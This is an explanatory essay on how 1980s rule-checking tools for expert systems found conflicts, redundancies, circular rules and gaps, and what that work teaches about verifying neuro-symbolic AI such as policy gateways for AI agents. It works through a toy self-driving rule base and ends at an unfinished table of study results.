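# What the verification of rule-based expert systems teaches about checking neuro-symbolic AI

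## What are expert systems and neuro-symbolic systems, and what does verifying them mean?

An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and applies them to the facts of a case to reach the conclusion the specialist would have reached, such as a diagnosis or tax advice. Firms and hospitals adopted these programs in the 1980s. A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples, with explicit symbols and rules or with another formal reasoner such as a proof checker. Between 1982 and the late 1990s, researchers developed methods for finding contradictions and omissions in the rules of expert systems. Neuro-symbolic systems also contain rules, and people's safety sometimes depends on them, so the older methods are an obvious place to look for help, though how much they help depends on what they assumed.

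### Rules, facts and the inference engine

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book on a Stanford program that advised doctors about antibiotics, divides an expert system into two main parts. The rule base stores the system's knowledge, mostly as if-then rules. The inference engine is the program that applies those rules to given facts and draws conclusions. The engine contains no medical knowledge, so it would produce tax advice if given rules about tax. This separation let vendors sell engines without rules, called "shells", for buyers to fill.

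Take a toy rule base for a car:

- Rule 1: if there is a pedestrian on the crossing, then there is an obstacle ahead.
- Rule 2: if there is an obstacle ahead, then stop.

Suppose the engine receives one input fact, that there is a pedestrian on the crossing. Rule 1 matches, so the engine adds "there is an obstacle ahead" to its stored facts. This is an intermediate conclusion, which other rules can use but nothing outside the program acts on. Rule 2 then matches and produces a final conclusion, "stop", which the car carries out. Working from facts to conclusions in this way is called forward chaining.

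In backward chaining, the engine starts from a question, such as "should the car stop?", and looks for a rule that ends in "stop". It finds Rule 2, which needs an obstacle. Rule 1 would supply the obstacle if there were a pedestrian. No rule concludes anything about pedestrians, so the engine has to ask a user or a sensor. MYCIN, the antibiotics program, mostly used backward chaining, so it could question a doctor along one line of reasoning at a time. Forward and backward chaining use the same logic but work through it in a different order.

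With a third rule, "if the light is green, then go", the rules contain both a conflict and a gap. If a pedestrian is on the crossing and the light is green, the rules yield both "stop" and "go". If the light is red and the crossing is empty, they yield nothing. Each rule looks sensible alone, and the contradiction runs through an intermediate conclusion, so a reader who compares the rules two at a time can easily miss it. Automatic checkers are designed to find such conflicts and gaps in rule bases with hundreds of rules.

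The engine determines what the car would actually do at that green light. ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised on cancer treatment, tried groups of rules in a fixed order, and once a rule had set a value, the engine tried no other rule for that value. An engine like this would never output both "stop" and "go"; it would pick one without reporting the conflict. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a study for NASA, warned that the choice among competing rules can depend on minor variations in the input, and that engines often take logical shortcuts for speed. The rules alone therefore do not fully determine the program's behaviour. Most checking still concentrated on the rules because, as O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) explain in *Expert system verification and validation*, builders who bought a shell assumed that its vendor had already verified the engine, although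 precise specifications of what an engine did were rare.

Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules, in the mid-1960s, and MYCIN grew out of it in the 1970s. By the time O'Keefe and O'Leary wrote their survey, one expert system configured VAX computers for the manufacturer Digital and another supported loan decisions in a bank. Work on checking expert systems began with a tool that searched ONCOCIN's rules for conflicts and missing cases, which Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982) described in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*. Expert systems fell out of fashion in the 1990s, and neural networks took over most of the field. For *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for earlier surveys on how to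 verify neuro-symbolic systems and found none.

### Building the system right, and building the right system

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users and the world actually require. The software engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

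The toy car shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the specification is that no permitted input may lead to both "stop" and "go". Two yes-or-no input facts give four combinations, so a program can try them all. It finds the one that violates the specification, and the builder changes Rule 3 to "if the light is green and there is no obstacle ahead, then go". When the program tries the combinations again, all four meet the specification. Then a cyclist falls off on the crossing. The rules have no term for cyclists, so the input facts are "no pedestrian" and "green light", and the car drives on. The verification was done correctly. The mistake was in the choice of facts and rules, and only someone who knew about roads, or a trial on one, could have exposed it.

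O'Keefe and O'Leary trace this difficulty to the nature of expert systems, which are both software and models. Like any software, they can have bugs, and someone can in principle remove them all. But the rules also model how an expert thinks about some part of the world, and no model is perfect, so a fully verified program can still contain a mistaken model. They also warn that a poorly validated system that gives wrong advice quickly, through a beautifully designed interface, may be dangerous because its polish leads people to trust it more than they should.

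Verification also needs a specification to check against, and in the 1980s there was often none. Rushby thought this was the underlying problem. Almost any output of a diagnostic program can look reasonable at first, and the error comes to light only at the autopsy or when a mechanic strips down the engine. He quotes two engineers, Green and Keyes, on the vicious circle that followed. Customers did not demand verification because nobody knew how to do it, and without that demand nobody learned.

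### What the system must never do

Rushby's solution was to divide the requirements. Service requirements concern the format of inputs and outputs, the speed of the program or the explanations it must offer, and he saw no reason to treat them differently from the requirements of ordinary software. The rest concern competence, and he divided these into desired and minimum requirements. A desired requirement states how well the system should perform, usually by comparison with human experts, while a minimum requirement states how badly it may perform. In medicine, "diagnose correctly in 90% of cases" is a desired requirement, and "never prescribe an overdose" is a minimum one.

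Desired requirements are hard to define even when they contain a number. Rushby describes a test in which a panel of experts judged MYCIN's recommendations mixed in with those of nine people, who ranged from students to medical faculty. The panel judged 65% of the program's recommendations correct, and none of the nine people scored better than 62.5%. The program and all nine people would have missed a 90% target, and "correct" meant only that the panel approved.

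Minimum requirements can be much more precise. Rushby's example is AALPS, a program that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft, sometimes for parachute drops in flight. Nobody could define the best loading plan, let alone recognise it. But the aircraft's balance must stay within certain limits at every step as crews move tanks around inside it and then push them out. A separate program can check this by computing the centre of gravity at each step of a proposed plan. It only has to detect plans that break these limits, which is far easier than finding a good plan.

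A safety property is a minimum requirement that something specified must never happen. Rushby said only that minimum requirements "may have much in common with system safety specifications". He was right to be cautious, because some minimum requirements, such as "answer at least half of all questions", have nothing to do with safety.

A sample of cases is enough to estimate whether a program diagnoses correctly 90% of the time, but not to show that it never prescribes an overdose. A single overdose proves that the program violates this safety property, while cases without one are only weak evidence that it satisfies the property. If 300 cases drawn at random from real use all turn out well, the true failure rate may still be about 1% (at the usual 95% confidence), which is far too high for overdoses. This is why methods that cover every permitted input, as the four-row check of the toy car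 did, are appealing. However, a program that never prescribes anything also satisfies the safety property, so the property needs to be paired with a desired requirement.

### Where the network stands in relation to the rules

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) is the best starting point for a current account of hybrid systems. It describes four scales on which any system can be placed: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The assurances scale is the one that bears on safety. It runs from networks that learned without any requirements, which people must test from outside, to networks whose architecture makes it impossible to violate a requirement. The paper covers a wide range of systems, including language models that call tools and networks with physical laws in their design. Chiatti and colleagues concede that their scales are only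 qualitative so far.

Renkhoff and colleagues compare two of the other classifications and complain that one, which has six types, often leaves it unclear where a system belongs. Someone who wants to check a system mostly needs to know where the learned part sits relative to the rules, because that determines what can be read. Four arrangements cover much of current practice.

The neuro-symbolic design closest to the old expert system uses a network to supply concepts to fixed rules. A concept is a symbol, such as "pedestrian", whose truth the network estimates from raw material like a camera image. The toy car becomes such a system when a camera and a network replace whoever used to supply the facts. *PL-Guard* (2026), a current example, filters a language model's replies. Its rules are written in ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can carry probabilities, and they refer to concepts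 such as whether the user's request is harmful and whether the model refused it. A person can read the rules, but the judgement that a particular request is harmful is learned, and nobody can read it from a network's millions of numerical weights. Some systems also train the network through the rules. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026) cites NeurASP, which treats a network's outputs as probabilities of facts and adjusts the network according to what follows from them under the rules. Such training can produce reasoning shortcuts, in which the network learns wrong meanings for its concepts but the final answers are still right.

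In other systems, a language model writes the rules, and a solver or proof checker applies them. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks work this way. *VERAFI* (2025) describes how a language model translates a plain-English document into SMT-LIB, a standard notation for solvers that determine whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The translator is learned, but people can inspect the rules it produces, and the system keeps an English version beside each one. *NOMOS* (2026) lists several recent systems that turn written policies into formal rules to control what an AI agent may do with its tools. *interwhen* (2026) goes further by having a language model write a specification from the policy, then write the checking code and a proof, in the proof language Lean, that the code agrees with the specification. Boehm's distinction still applies, because the machine can now do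 much of the verifying, but a person still has to make sure that the specification matches the policy and that its rules do not conflict.

Rules can also shape the training of a network. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, ran classical rule-based driving planners in simulation and recorded both the path the car took and the outcome of each rule. They turned these records into text and used the text and the paths to fine-tune a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to drive. A reader can inspect the planners' rules and the records, but these are training material, and the network does the driving afterwards.

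A more mathematical version of the same idea turns a rule into a penalty during training. Let *a* be the network's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that there is an obstacle ahead, and *b* the degree to which it chooses to stop. One common formula from fuzzy logic gives the rule "if obstacle, then stop" the truth value

min(1, 1 − *a* + *b*).

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3, the rule is true to degree 0.4, and the shortfall of 0.6 becomes a penalty that training tries to reduce. The network can reduce it either by stopping more readily or by giving obstacles lower scores, and the formula treats both the same. Even a small average penalty at the end of training doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rule on the next street.

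Finally, rules can filter a network's actions. Researchers often call such a filter a shield. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the release of a commercial version by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, in March 2026. A gateway between an AI agent and its tools checks every request against policies written in Cedar, a language for access rules. AWS explains that the gateway blocks all requests by default and allows only those that the policies permit. People can read and analyse these policies even if they can't interpret the agent, which is the learned part. The gateway's facts are also unusually reliable. If a policy depends on which tool the agent is trying to call and with what arguments, the gateway receives both as exact data. By contrast, a filter that forbids a car from driving towards an obstacle depends on something else to detect the obstacle,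 most likely another network.

Real systems mix these arrangements. In PL-Guard, a language model writes the rules before the filter goes into use, and AWS lets customers write policies in plain English, which the product converts into Cedar. Some designs leave the final output to a network. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, a logic solver makes the driving decision and a network works out the final path, so a proof about the decision does not by itself cover the path. In *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (2026), a rule-based solver answers questions about traffic scenes whenever it can and a language model answers the rest, so a guarantee for the solver would not cover the language model's answers.

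### Two assumptions

The verification methods of the 1980s assumed that the input facts were true. Suwa and colleagues stated that every value in ONCOCIN was known with certainty, and their checker relied on this to assume that exactly one row of its table of cases applied to any patient. But a value treated as certain could still be wrong. If a nurse typed in the wrong blood count, the program would reason from it as if it were correct. Not every system assumed certainty, since MYCIN worked with degrees of evidence. Still, the checkers dealt with rules and left the facts to somebody else, usually a person who could look at the patient. When a neural network supplies the facts, its mistakes become part of the system that verifiers must show to be safe.

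They also assumed that people wrote the rules, though not that the rules were correct. Suwa and colleagues list several sources of error, including gaps in the expert's knowledge, misunderstandings between the expert and the engineer who encoded that knowledge, and typing mistakes. Their checker showed suspicious rules to the expert, who could judge which were real errors. A language model can write rules that are plausible but wrong, as *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) acknowledges of its own method, and there is no expert who remembers what each rule was for. The nearest substitute is the document the model worked from. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the language model only fills in a fixed form for each sentence of a policy, and ordinary code assembles the rules. Every rule keeps the identifier of its sentence, so a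 reviewer can check a doubtful rule against the original text.

Some hybrid systems loosen one of these assumptions slightly, and others loosen both. Renkhoff and colleagues concluded that existing techniques were partly sufficient for checking the symbolic and neural parts separately, but that some hybrid designs required adjusted or new methods. A safety property, however, applies to the whole system. The question is which of the old checks still count as evidence for such a property when a neural network supplies the facts or a model generates the rules, and which old failures will recur.

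## How do rule checkers find contradictions and gaps?

A rule checker searches a rule base for patterns that mistakes tend to leave behind. A slightly larger version of the toy car contains most of these patterns and is still small enough to check by hand. The car now receives three inputs: the light (red, amber or green), the object ahead (pedestrian, vehicle or none) and whether a siren is sounding behind it (yes or no). It has five rules:

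- R1: if the light is red, then stop.
- R2: if the object is a pedestrian, then stop.
- R3: if the light is green and there is no object, then go.
- R4: if there is a siren, then go.
- R5: if the light is red and the object is a pedestrian, then stop.

R4 is meant to make the car clear the way for ambulances. "Stop" and "go" form an impermissible set: they must never hold together. Three lights, three objects and two siren values make 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 environments, that is, permitted combinations of inputs. The rules lead to these conclusions:

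| Light | Object | No siren | Siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | pedestrian | stop (R1, R2, R5) | stop (R1, R2, R5) and go (R4) |
| red | vehicle | stop (R1) | stop (R1) and go (R4) |
| red | none | stop (R1) | stop (R1) and go (R4) |
| amber | pedestrian | stop (R2) | stop (R2) and go (R4) |
| amber | vehicle | nothing | go (R4) |
| amber | none | nothing | go (R4) |
| green | pedestrian | stop (R2) | stop (R2) and go (R4) |
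| green | vehicle | nothing | go (R4) |
| green | none | go (R3) | go (R3, R4) |

Five environments yield both "stop" and "go", and three yield nothing.

### Four kinds of anomaly

For most of the 1980s, each checking tool had its own informal definitions, and different tools often used the same names for them. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) replaced these with four definitions in logic. Let *K* be the rule base, *E* a permitted environment, and *F*(*K*, *E*) the set of final conclusions that follow from *K* when the inputs are *E*.

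A rule *r* is redundant if its removal never makes a difference:

*F*(*K*, *E*) = *F*(*K* without *r*, *E*) for every *E*.

R5 is redundant because R1 already yields "stop" whenever R5 fires. Exact duplicates are also redundant, as is any rule that can never fire, such as one that requires the light to be red and green at once. A rule also counts as redundant if nothing uses its conclusion, often because of a typing error. In the survey's example, a rule concludes that someone is a "PROFESOR", a word that appears nowhere else.

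A rule base contains a conflict if, for some *E*, every member of some impermissible set holds. Preece and colleagues call this ambivalence. Some members of the set may be inputs rather than conclusions. Zhang and Luqi (1999), in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, add that the rules cause a conflict but only certain facts expose it. The driving rules look consistent on any trip without a siren. A checker therefore has to consider all permitted environments, not just the facts the program currently holds.

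Rules are circular when each rule's conclusion is a condition of the next and the last rule's conclusion is a condition of the first. The driving rules are not circular, because none of them uses another's conclusion. Adding two rules would create a loop: "if there is a siren, then an emergency vehicle is near" and "if an emergency vehicle is near, then there is a siren". An engine that chains backward could follow this loop forever. Many engines detect loops, though, and in those engines the two rules are harmless if a sensor or a user can supply the facts.

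Finally, a gap is an environment for which *F*(*K*, *E*) is empty. The survey's term is deficiency.

Rushby had complained that the theory behind such checks was poorly understood. Preece and Shinghal disagree in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, and they seem to be right on this point, since all the older tools' checks can be restated in these terms. Interpreting an anomaly is harder than finding it, because all four kinds are symptoms, and the same symptom can have several causes. R5 may be a harmless leftover, or its author may have meant to write "amber and vehicle", which is one of the three combinations without a conclusion. In that case the redundant rule is the only trace of the missing one, and deleting it without adding the missing rule will make the fault harder to find.

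Real systems contained both harmless and harmful anomalies. In a Bell Canada fault-diagnosis program that Preece and Shinghal checked, one rule required four warning lamps to be lit and another required three of the same four. The four-lamp rule looked superfluous, but deleting it would have changed the program's advice about which circuit cards to replace, because the engine tried rules in order and the builders had deliberately put that rule first. The checker also reported a missing rule for a case in which a fuse had not blown but had been replaced anyway, and no rule was needed there. By contrast, a rule in a NASA program was wrong. It required one component to be off and the gyro to be on, a combination that had been declared impossible, and the component's condition should have read "on".

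A program can work out that "stop" and "not stop" exclude each other, but it cannot tell from the symbols alone that "stop" and "go" do, or "male" and "pregnant", the survey's example. Preece and colleagues expect the experts to supply the impermissible sets, though not necessarily all at the start, since a first round of checking often shows that more are needed. If nobody declares that "stop" and "go" exclude each other, a checker that relies on such declarations will find no conflict in the driving rules.

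### Tables and pairs of rules

The Rule Checker Program, the 1982 tool for ONCOCIN's rules, is the earliest of the five tools in the survey. It works from tables much like the one above. As Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe explain in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, the program first groups the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one chemotherapy. For each group, it collects every input the rules use, lists all combinations of input values, and marks which rules would fire for each combination and what they would conclude.

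The worked example is the dose of the drug cytoxan in a chemotherapy called CVP. The dose depends on whether the blood counts call for a lower dose, on the number of the treatment cycle, and on whether this is the first cycle after significant radiation. The cycle number can be any whole number, but the rules mention only the value 1, so the table needs just "1" and "other". With two values for each of the three conditions, there are eight combinations. For one of them, two rules set different doses, which is a conflict, and for another, two rules set the same dose, which the program marks as redundancy. Two combinations have no rule, so for each the program drafts a rule's conditions in English and leaves the dose blank for a person to fill in.

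The program also partly accounts for how ONCOCIN's engine works. One rule in the table gives a different dose from another, but the program does not report a conflict because the rule is a default, which the engine tries only after the ordinary rules have failed. Suwa and colleagues considered conflict the only inconsistency certain to be a true error and wanted the expert to judge everything else.

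Applied to the driving rules, this method reproduces the table at the start of the section, including all five conflicts and all three gaps. The builder doesn't need to declare anything about "stop" and "go" if they are two values of one quantity, "action". The method would also mark R3 and R4 as redundant for a green light, an empty road and a siren, since both yield "go". Neither rule is redundant by the 1992 definition, because each is the only source of "go" in some other environment.

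The original definition of a conflict covers any two rules that can fire in the same situation. Preece and colleagues describe the program's search more narrowly in their survey, saying it compares only rules where the conditions of one include those of the other. That would exclude R1 ("red") and R4 ("siren"). The original account is the better guide, since the survey's own sample table marks a conflict of the wider kind.

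The program's real weakness is chains. Suppose R4 is split in two:

- R4a: if there is a siren, then the way must be cleared.
- R4b: if the way must be cleared, then go.

R4a and R4b now belong to different tables. In the table for "action", "the way must be cleared" becomes another column, as if its truth didn't depend on anything else. The program can still report that a red light clashes with having to clear the way, but it doesn't trace the clash back to the siren. In longer rule bases it will also report gaps for combinations of intermediate conclusions that can never occur.

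*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) describes CHECK, a program from the aerospace company Lockheed for examining rule bases written for the company's own shell. CHECK compares every rule with every other rule, rather than listing combinations of inputs, and keeps the results in three tables. The first records whether the conditions of each pair of rules are the same or different, or whether one set contains the other. The second does the same for their conclusions. The third records where one rule's conclusion is a condition of another, and the program follows those links to find circular chains.

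The five rules make ten pairs. R1 and R5 have the same conclusion, and R5's conditions include R1's, so CHECK correctly reports that R1 makes R5 unnecessary. R1 and R4 have conflicting conclusions, but CHECK reports nothing because their conditions, "red" and "siren", are different. It misses all five conflicts in this way because it does not account for different conditions being true at the same time. The survey describes CHECK slightly inconsistently. Its text restricts conflicts to rules with identical conditions, while a sample table also includes a pair in which one set of conditions contains the other. CHECK misses the conflict between R1 and R4 on either reading.

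To find gaps, CHECK looks for values that no rule mentions. In the driving rules these are "amber", "vehicle" and "no siren", a useful hint because the three gaps involve exactly those values. Nguyen and colleagues listed this as a check for missing rules, but Preece and colleagues point out that it only detects missing values. Suppose the builder adds a single rule: "if the light is amber, the object is a vehicle and there is no siren, then stop". Every value now appears in a rule, so CHECK reports nothing, but two of the three gaps remain.

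### Following chains back to the inputs

KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, was the first of the five tools to handle chains properly. For each conclusion it computes a label, which consists of all the minimal sets of inputs that produce that conclusion. A set is minimal if dropping any input from it would break the derivation.

The program begins with rules whose conditions are all inputs. With R4 in its split form, these are R1, R2, R3, R4a and R5. R4a gives "the way must be cleared" the label {siren}. The program then moves up one level, to rules that depend on conclusions it has already processed. When it reaches R4b, it replaces "the way must be cleared" with that conclusion's label, so "go" receives {siren} as one of its minimal sets. The intermediate step has disappeared. However long a chain is, the end result is expressed in inputs alone:

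- label of "stop": {red} or {pedestrian}
- label of "go": {green, no object} or {siren}

R5 contributed {red, pedestrian} to "stop", but the program discarded it because {red} is sufficient.

To find conflicts, the program joins each set in the label of "stop" to each set in the label of "go" and checks whether the result is permitted. Of the four results, {red, green, no object} is impossible because a light has one colour, and {pedestrian, green, no object} is impossible because the road ahead cannot be both occupied and empty. The other two, {red, siren} and {pedestrian, siren}, are permitted and together cover all five conflicting environments, so the builder reads two short reports instead of five long ones.

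To find redundancy, the program looks for rules that are not the sole source of any minimal set, which picks out R5. It is not always safe to remove all the rules it reports. Suppose the original R4 is still in the rule base alongside R4a and R4b. Two routes then lead from "siren" to "go", and neither R4 nor R4b is the sole source of {siren}, so the program reports both as redundant. The builder can remove either one, but if both are removed, the car no longer responds to sirens.

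*Knowledge-Base Reduction* (Ginsberg, 1988) describes a method that in principle detects every possible contradiction and redundancy in a rule base, which the earlier tools could not guarantee. This holds provided that the rules are no more expressive than propositional logic, in which each statement is either true or false, as in the driving rules. Ginsberg's program, KB-Reducer, does not look for gaps. If the rules contain a circular chain, the program can't arrange them in levels, so it reports the circle and checks nothing else.

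Boeing later extended the method to rules with arithmetic, such as "if the speed is above 50 and the distance is below 20". *Knowledge Base Reduction for Verifying Rule Bases Containing Equations* (Williamson and Dahl, 1993) describes this version, KB-Reducer3, which had to give up the guarantee because no procedure can decide every question about such formulas. It uses quick rules of thumb, so it sometimes misses an anomaly and occasionally reports one that isn't real. It also tests for "completeness", but here that means every declared value of an output can be reached from some input. The driving rules pass this test despite their three gaps, because some inputs lead to "stop" and others to "go". A developer who saw only the word "complete" in a report could easily conclude that the rules had no gaps.

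EVA, a later Lockheed project, works in the opposite direction, from a possible conflict back to the inputs that would cause it. *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues, describes a planned set of checkers that would translate rules from many different shells into a single logical language. The developer declares which statements are incompatible. EVA then tries to prove that both statements in an incompatible pair can hold, working back through the rules and assuming whatever inputs the proof requires. For "stop" and "go", it could derive "stop" from R1 by assuming a red light and "go" from R4 by assuming a siren. A red light and a siren together would therefore produce the conflict.

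EVA then asks the developer whether those facts could ever occur together. If the answer is no, it stores the combination as a new constraint. This is a sensible way to collect knowledge that nobody thought to write down, but a wrong answer hides real conflicts. For example, a developer who believes ambulances never come up behind a car at a red light will remove three of the five conflicts from all later reports.

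A proof can also establish redundancy. EVA removes R5 from the rule base, assumes a red light and a pedestrian, and tries to derive "stop" from the remaining rules. R1 is enough to derive it, so R5 is redundant. The developer can also declare that two words mean the same thing or that one class includes another. EVA can then detect that a rule about submarines contradicts a rule about ships, which a comparison of symbols would miss. However, EVA checks for gaps only by looking for missing values, as CHECK does. Preece and colleagues also complain that the publications on EVA don't clearly separate finished work from planned work and contain only toy examples, so nobody could tell whether the theorem proving would work on a large rule base.

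The survey's authors built the fifth tool, COVER, which may bias their comparison of it with the others. COVER checks at three levels, and the user chooses how many to run. The integrity check looks for inputs, conditions and conclusions that connect to nothing. The rule check compares pairs of rules, as CHECK does. The environment check computes minimal input sets, as KB-Reducer does. Running the checks that need less computation first also keeps the reports readable. If two rules draw opposite conclusions from "the way must be cleared", the rule check reports that pair once, while the environment check repeats the conflict for every route by which the program can reach that condition.

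COVER introduced a search for gaps that takes chains into account without listing every combination of inputs. It combines only inputs that existing rules connect, on the assumption that unrelated inputs seldom belong in a missing rule. It also tries small combinations before large ones. When it finds a combination that contributes to no conclusion, it reports it and skips any larger combination that contains it.

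With the driving rules, COVER would start with single values. "Amber", "vehicle" and "no siren" occur in none of the minimal sets, so it would report these three and stop. The reports are brief but too broad, because an amber light with a pedestrian does lead to "stop". Preece and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a full table with 49 inputs would describe every missing case with 49 values, and nobody could see what was missing. They are less convincing about the other shortcut. They write that the shortcuts never lose a missing case, but soon concede that COVER may overlook a missing rule if its inputs don't already appear together in the rule base. This exception is serious because someone who never thought about sirens and traffic lights together will have written no rule that connects them, and COVER uses the existing rules to determine which inputs belong together.

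### What checking costs

The integrity check compares each rule against lists of known symbols, so the work grows in proportion to the number of rules. For pairwise checks, the work grows with the square of that number, because *n* rules make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The driving rules make 10 pairs, and 570 rules make 162,165. A computer of the 1980s could do either kind of check routinely.

For checks that follow chains of rules, Preece and Shinghal estimate the number of paths through a rule base as *b* to the power *d*, where *b* is the average number of conditions in a rule and *d* is the average number of rules in a chain. With three conditions per rule, there are 9 paths for chains of two rules and 59,049 for chains of ten. The formula is rough, but it shows why chain length matters more than the size of the rule base.

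The recorded times fit this. KB-Reducer took 10 hours of processor time to check a base of 570 rules and generated 35,000 environments. Preece and colleagues found that acceptable because the check can run unattended and a later change should require rechecking only the affected part. At Boeing, KB-Reducer3 analysed one base of 123 rules in just over 5 minutes and another of 156 rules in roughly 120 hours. Williamson and Dahl concluded that the number of rules is a poor guide to running time because it ignores how densely the rules are connected. On most of the bases they tried, the program got stuck while computing labels. They therefore interrupted it and checked the rules it had processed, typically about two thirds of the base. Any anomalies found there were anomalies of the whole base, but a clean result was no evidence about the remaining third.

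Preece and Shinghal were more optimistic. COVER never came near its worst case on the five systems they checked, because the chains were short, and they suspected that short chains were the norm. They admit that five systems are not many, and Boeing's experience suggests otherwise. Glover and Greenberg (1988), in *Logical Testing for Rule-Base Management*, show that the difficulty disappears in a very restricted case. If the rules are simple implications, such as "siren implies go", a procedure can detect contradictions and circles in time proportional to the size of the rule base.

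Finding gaps takes a lot of computation for another reason. A complete table for *p* inputs with *m* values each has *m* to the power *p* rows, even if there are no chains. The Rule Checker Program could still check for gaps because ONCOCIN's rules fell into small groups, one for each drug and treatment. But the COVER group had two rule bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90% of the rules set the same quantity, so sorting them by what they concluded would have left one enormous table.

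COVER's shortcuts save the most work in cases like these. For a base of 144 rules with 49 inputs of three values each, it generated about 11,000 environments, while a complete table would have 3^49 rows, or about 2.4 × 10^23. For a base of 162 rules with 16 inputs of six values each, it generated 168,000 environments, while a complete table would have 6^16 rows, or about 2.8 × 10^12 (the survey's figure is six times too large). No computer could have completed the larger table. However, COVER's shortcuts may cause it to miss gaps that a complete table would reveal.

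### What the tools took for granted

Each of these results depends on how the engine behaves. KB-Reducer, for example, assumes that any rule whose conditions hold can fire and that all the available inputs are present before reasoning begins. ONCOCIN's engine does not work this way, because it stops at the first rule that sets a value. Preece and Shinghal count it as a strength that one can check the rules without the engine, but they add that somebody must then verify that the engine has the properties the checker assumes.

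One of those properties is that inference is monotonic, meaning a new fact can add conclusions but never withdraw any. Many ordinary rules lack this property. For example, the rule "go, unless something is known to be in the way" yields "go" until a sensor reports a pedestrian, and then the program must withdraw that conclusion. Zhang and Luqi describe rule languages in which deriving "not *D*" deletes *D* from the program's memory. The final facts can then depend on the order in which the rules fired, so a definition of conflict that ignores order no longer describes what the program does.

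The tools also exclude certainty factors, the numbers MYCIN and its successors used to express how strongly a conclusion followed. These numbers change what the four anomalies mean. If the rules support "stop" with 0.6 and "go" with 0.3, the program isn't contradicting itself, because it may be weighing the evidence. But a duplicate rule is no longer harmless. Van Soest (1986) explains in *Consistency and Completeness of a Knowledge Base* that the engine counts the same evidence twice and gives the conclusion more weight than the expert intended. Preece and colleagues left certainty factors out because their meaning was too poorly defined to reason about, although a few people had begun to work on the problem.

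Every tool that searches for gaps needs a list of the inputs and the values each may take. In van Soest's method, before comparing any rules, a program checks that each one mentions only declared objects and attributes, and only values from the declared range. This catches misspellings with little effort. The declarations also limit what later checks can find. The driving rules have 18 environments because the declarations list three lights, three objects and two siren values, so no checker can detect that the rules don't cover a fallen tree.

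A complete search is sometimes impossible even within the vocabulary. Rules with variables, such as "for any *x*, if *x* is an ambulance, then make way for *x*", belong to first-order logic. Zhang and Luqi note that no algorithm can find every inconsistency and redundancy in an arbitrary rule base of that kind, so the builder of a checker has to restrict the rules or accept that the checker will miss some of these problems.

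### A repair that removes every anomaly

The driving rules satisfy all these assumptions, so it is possible to repair them completely. R5 is redundant and can go. R4 causes all five conflicts, so it should apply only when neither a red light nor a pedestrian requires the car to stop. Explicit stop rules fill the three gaps. The repaired rule base is:

- R1: if the light is red, then stop.
- R2: if the object is a pedestrian, then stop.
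- R3: if the light is green and there is no object, then go.
- R4: if there is a siren, the light is not red and the object is not a pedestrian, then go.
- R6: if the light is amber and there is no siren, then stop.
- R7: if the light is green, the object is a vehicle and there is no siren, then stop.

Each environment now leads to exactly one conclusion, 13 to "stop" and 5 to "go". Every rule is the only source of a conclusion in at least one environment, and no rules form a circle, so no anomaly remains by the 1992 definitions. None of the five tools would report a conflict or a gap. The Rule Checker Program would still mark harmless overlaps as redundancy, for example when R1 and R2 both yield "stop" for a pedestrian at a red light.

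The car will still drive into a vehicle in front of it if a siren sounds behind and the light is green or amber, because R4 yields "go". This fault was already in two cells of the first table, but no check reported it because each of those cells contained exactly one conclusion.

The way the builder filled the gaps helped to keep it hidden. R7 includes the condition "no siren" because the gap report did. If the builder had written the more natural rule "if the object is a vehicle, then stop", it would have clashed with R4 whenever a siren sounded at a green or amber light. A checker would have reported the clash, and the builder would have had to decide which rule should take priority. A repair that covers exactly the reported cases clears the report without raising that question.

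A checker can find the fault if someone declares "vehicle" and "go" to be an impermissible set, since the 1992 definition allows such a set to contain an input as well as a conclusion. KB-Reducer's comparison of labels or EVA's backward search would then identify R4. But the declaration is too strict for real traffic, where cars often drive behind other vehicles. A better one would mention the distance to the vehicle ahead and whether that vehicle is moving, but the vocabulary has no terms for either. When a well-formed rule describes the world badly, van Soest calls this an empirical problem, and he leaves most such faults to experts in the field.

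## Did rule checking find the faults that mattered?

The repaired driving rules contain no anomaly but would still make the car hit the vehicle ahead. Experiments are needed to find out how many real rule bases had faults like that, and how many of their other faults a checker would have caught, but researchers ran surprisingly few. In *Building the Right System Right* (1998), Preece could list only five studies of how well any checking method for expert systems worked.

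Two of the five studies looked at programs as their builders had left them. A team at Concordia University in Montreal ran the checker COVER on delivered systems, and two researchers at the institute SRI looked for errors in a NASA prototype. Studies like these find real errors, but nobody knows how many they miss. In the other three, at the University of Minnesota, the contractor SAIC and the University of Savoie, the experimenters put known errors, called seeded faults, into a working system to measure what share each method found. The weakness of this design is that the experimenters invent the errors, which may not be realistic.

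### Alarms in finished systems

Preece and Shinghal carried out the Concordia study on five systems whose builders had tested them to their own satisfaction and handed them over to users. The 1998 comparison gives the number of anomalies for four of these:

| System | Purpose | Rules | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
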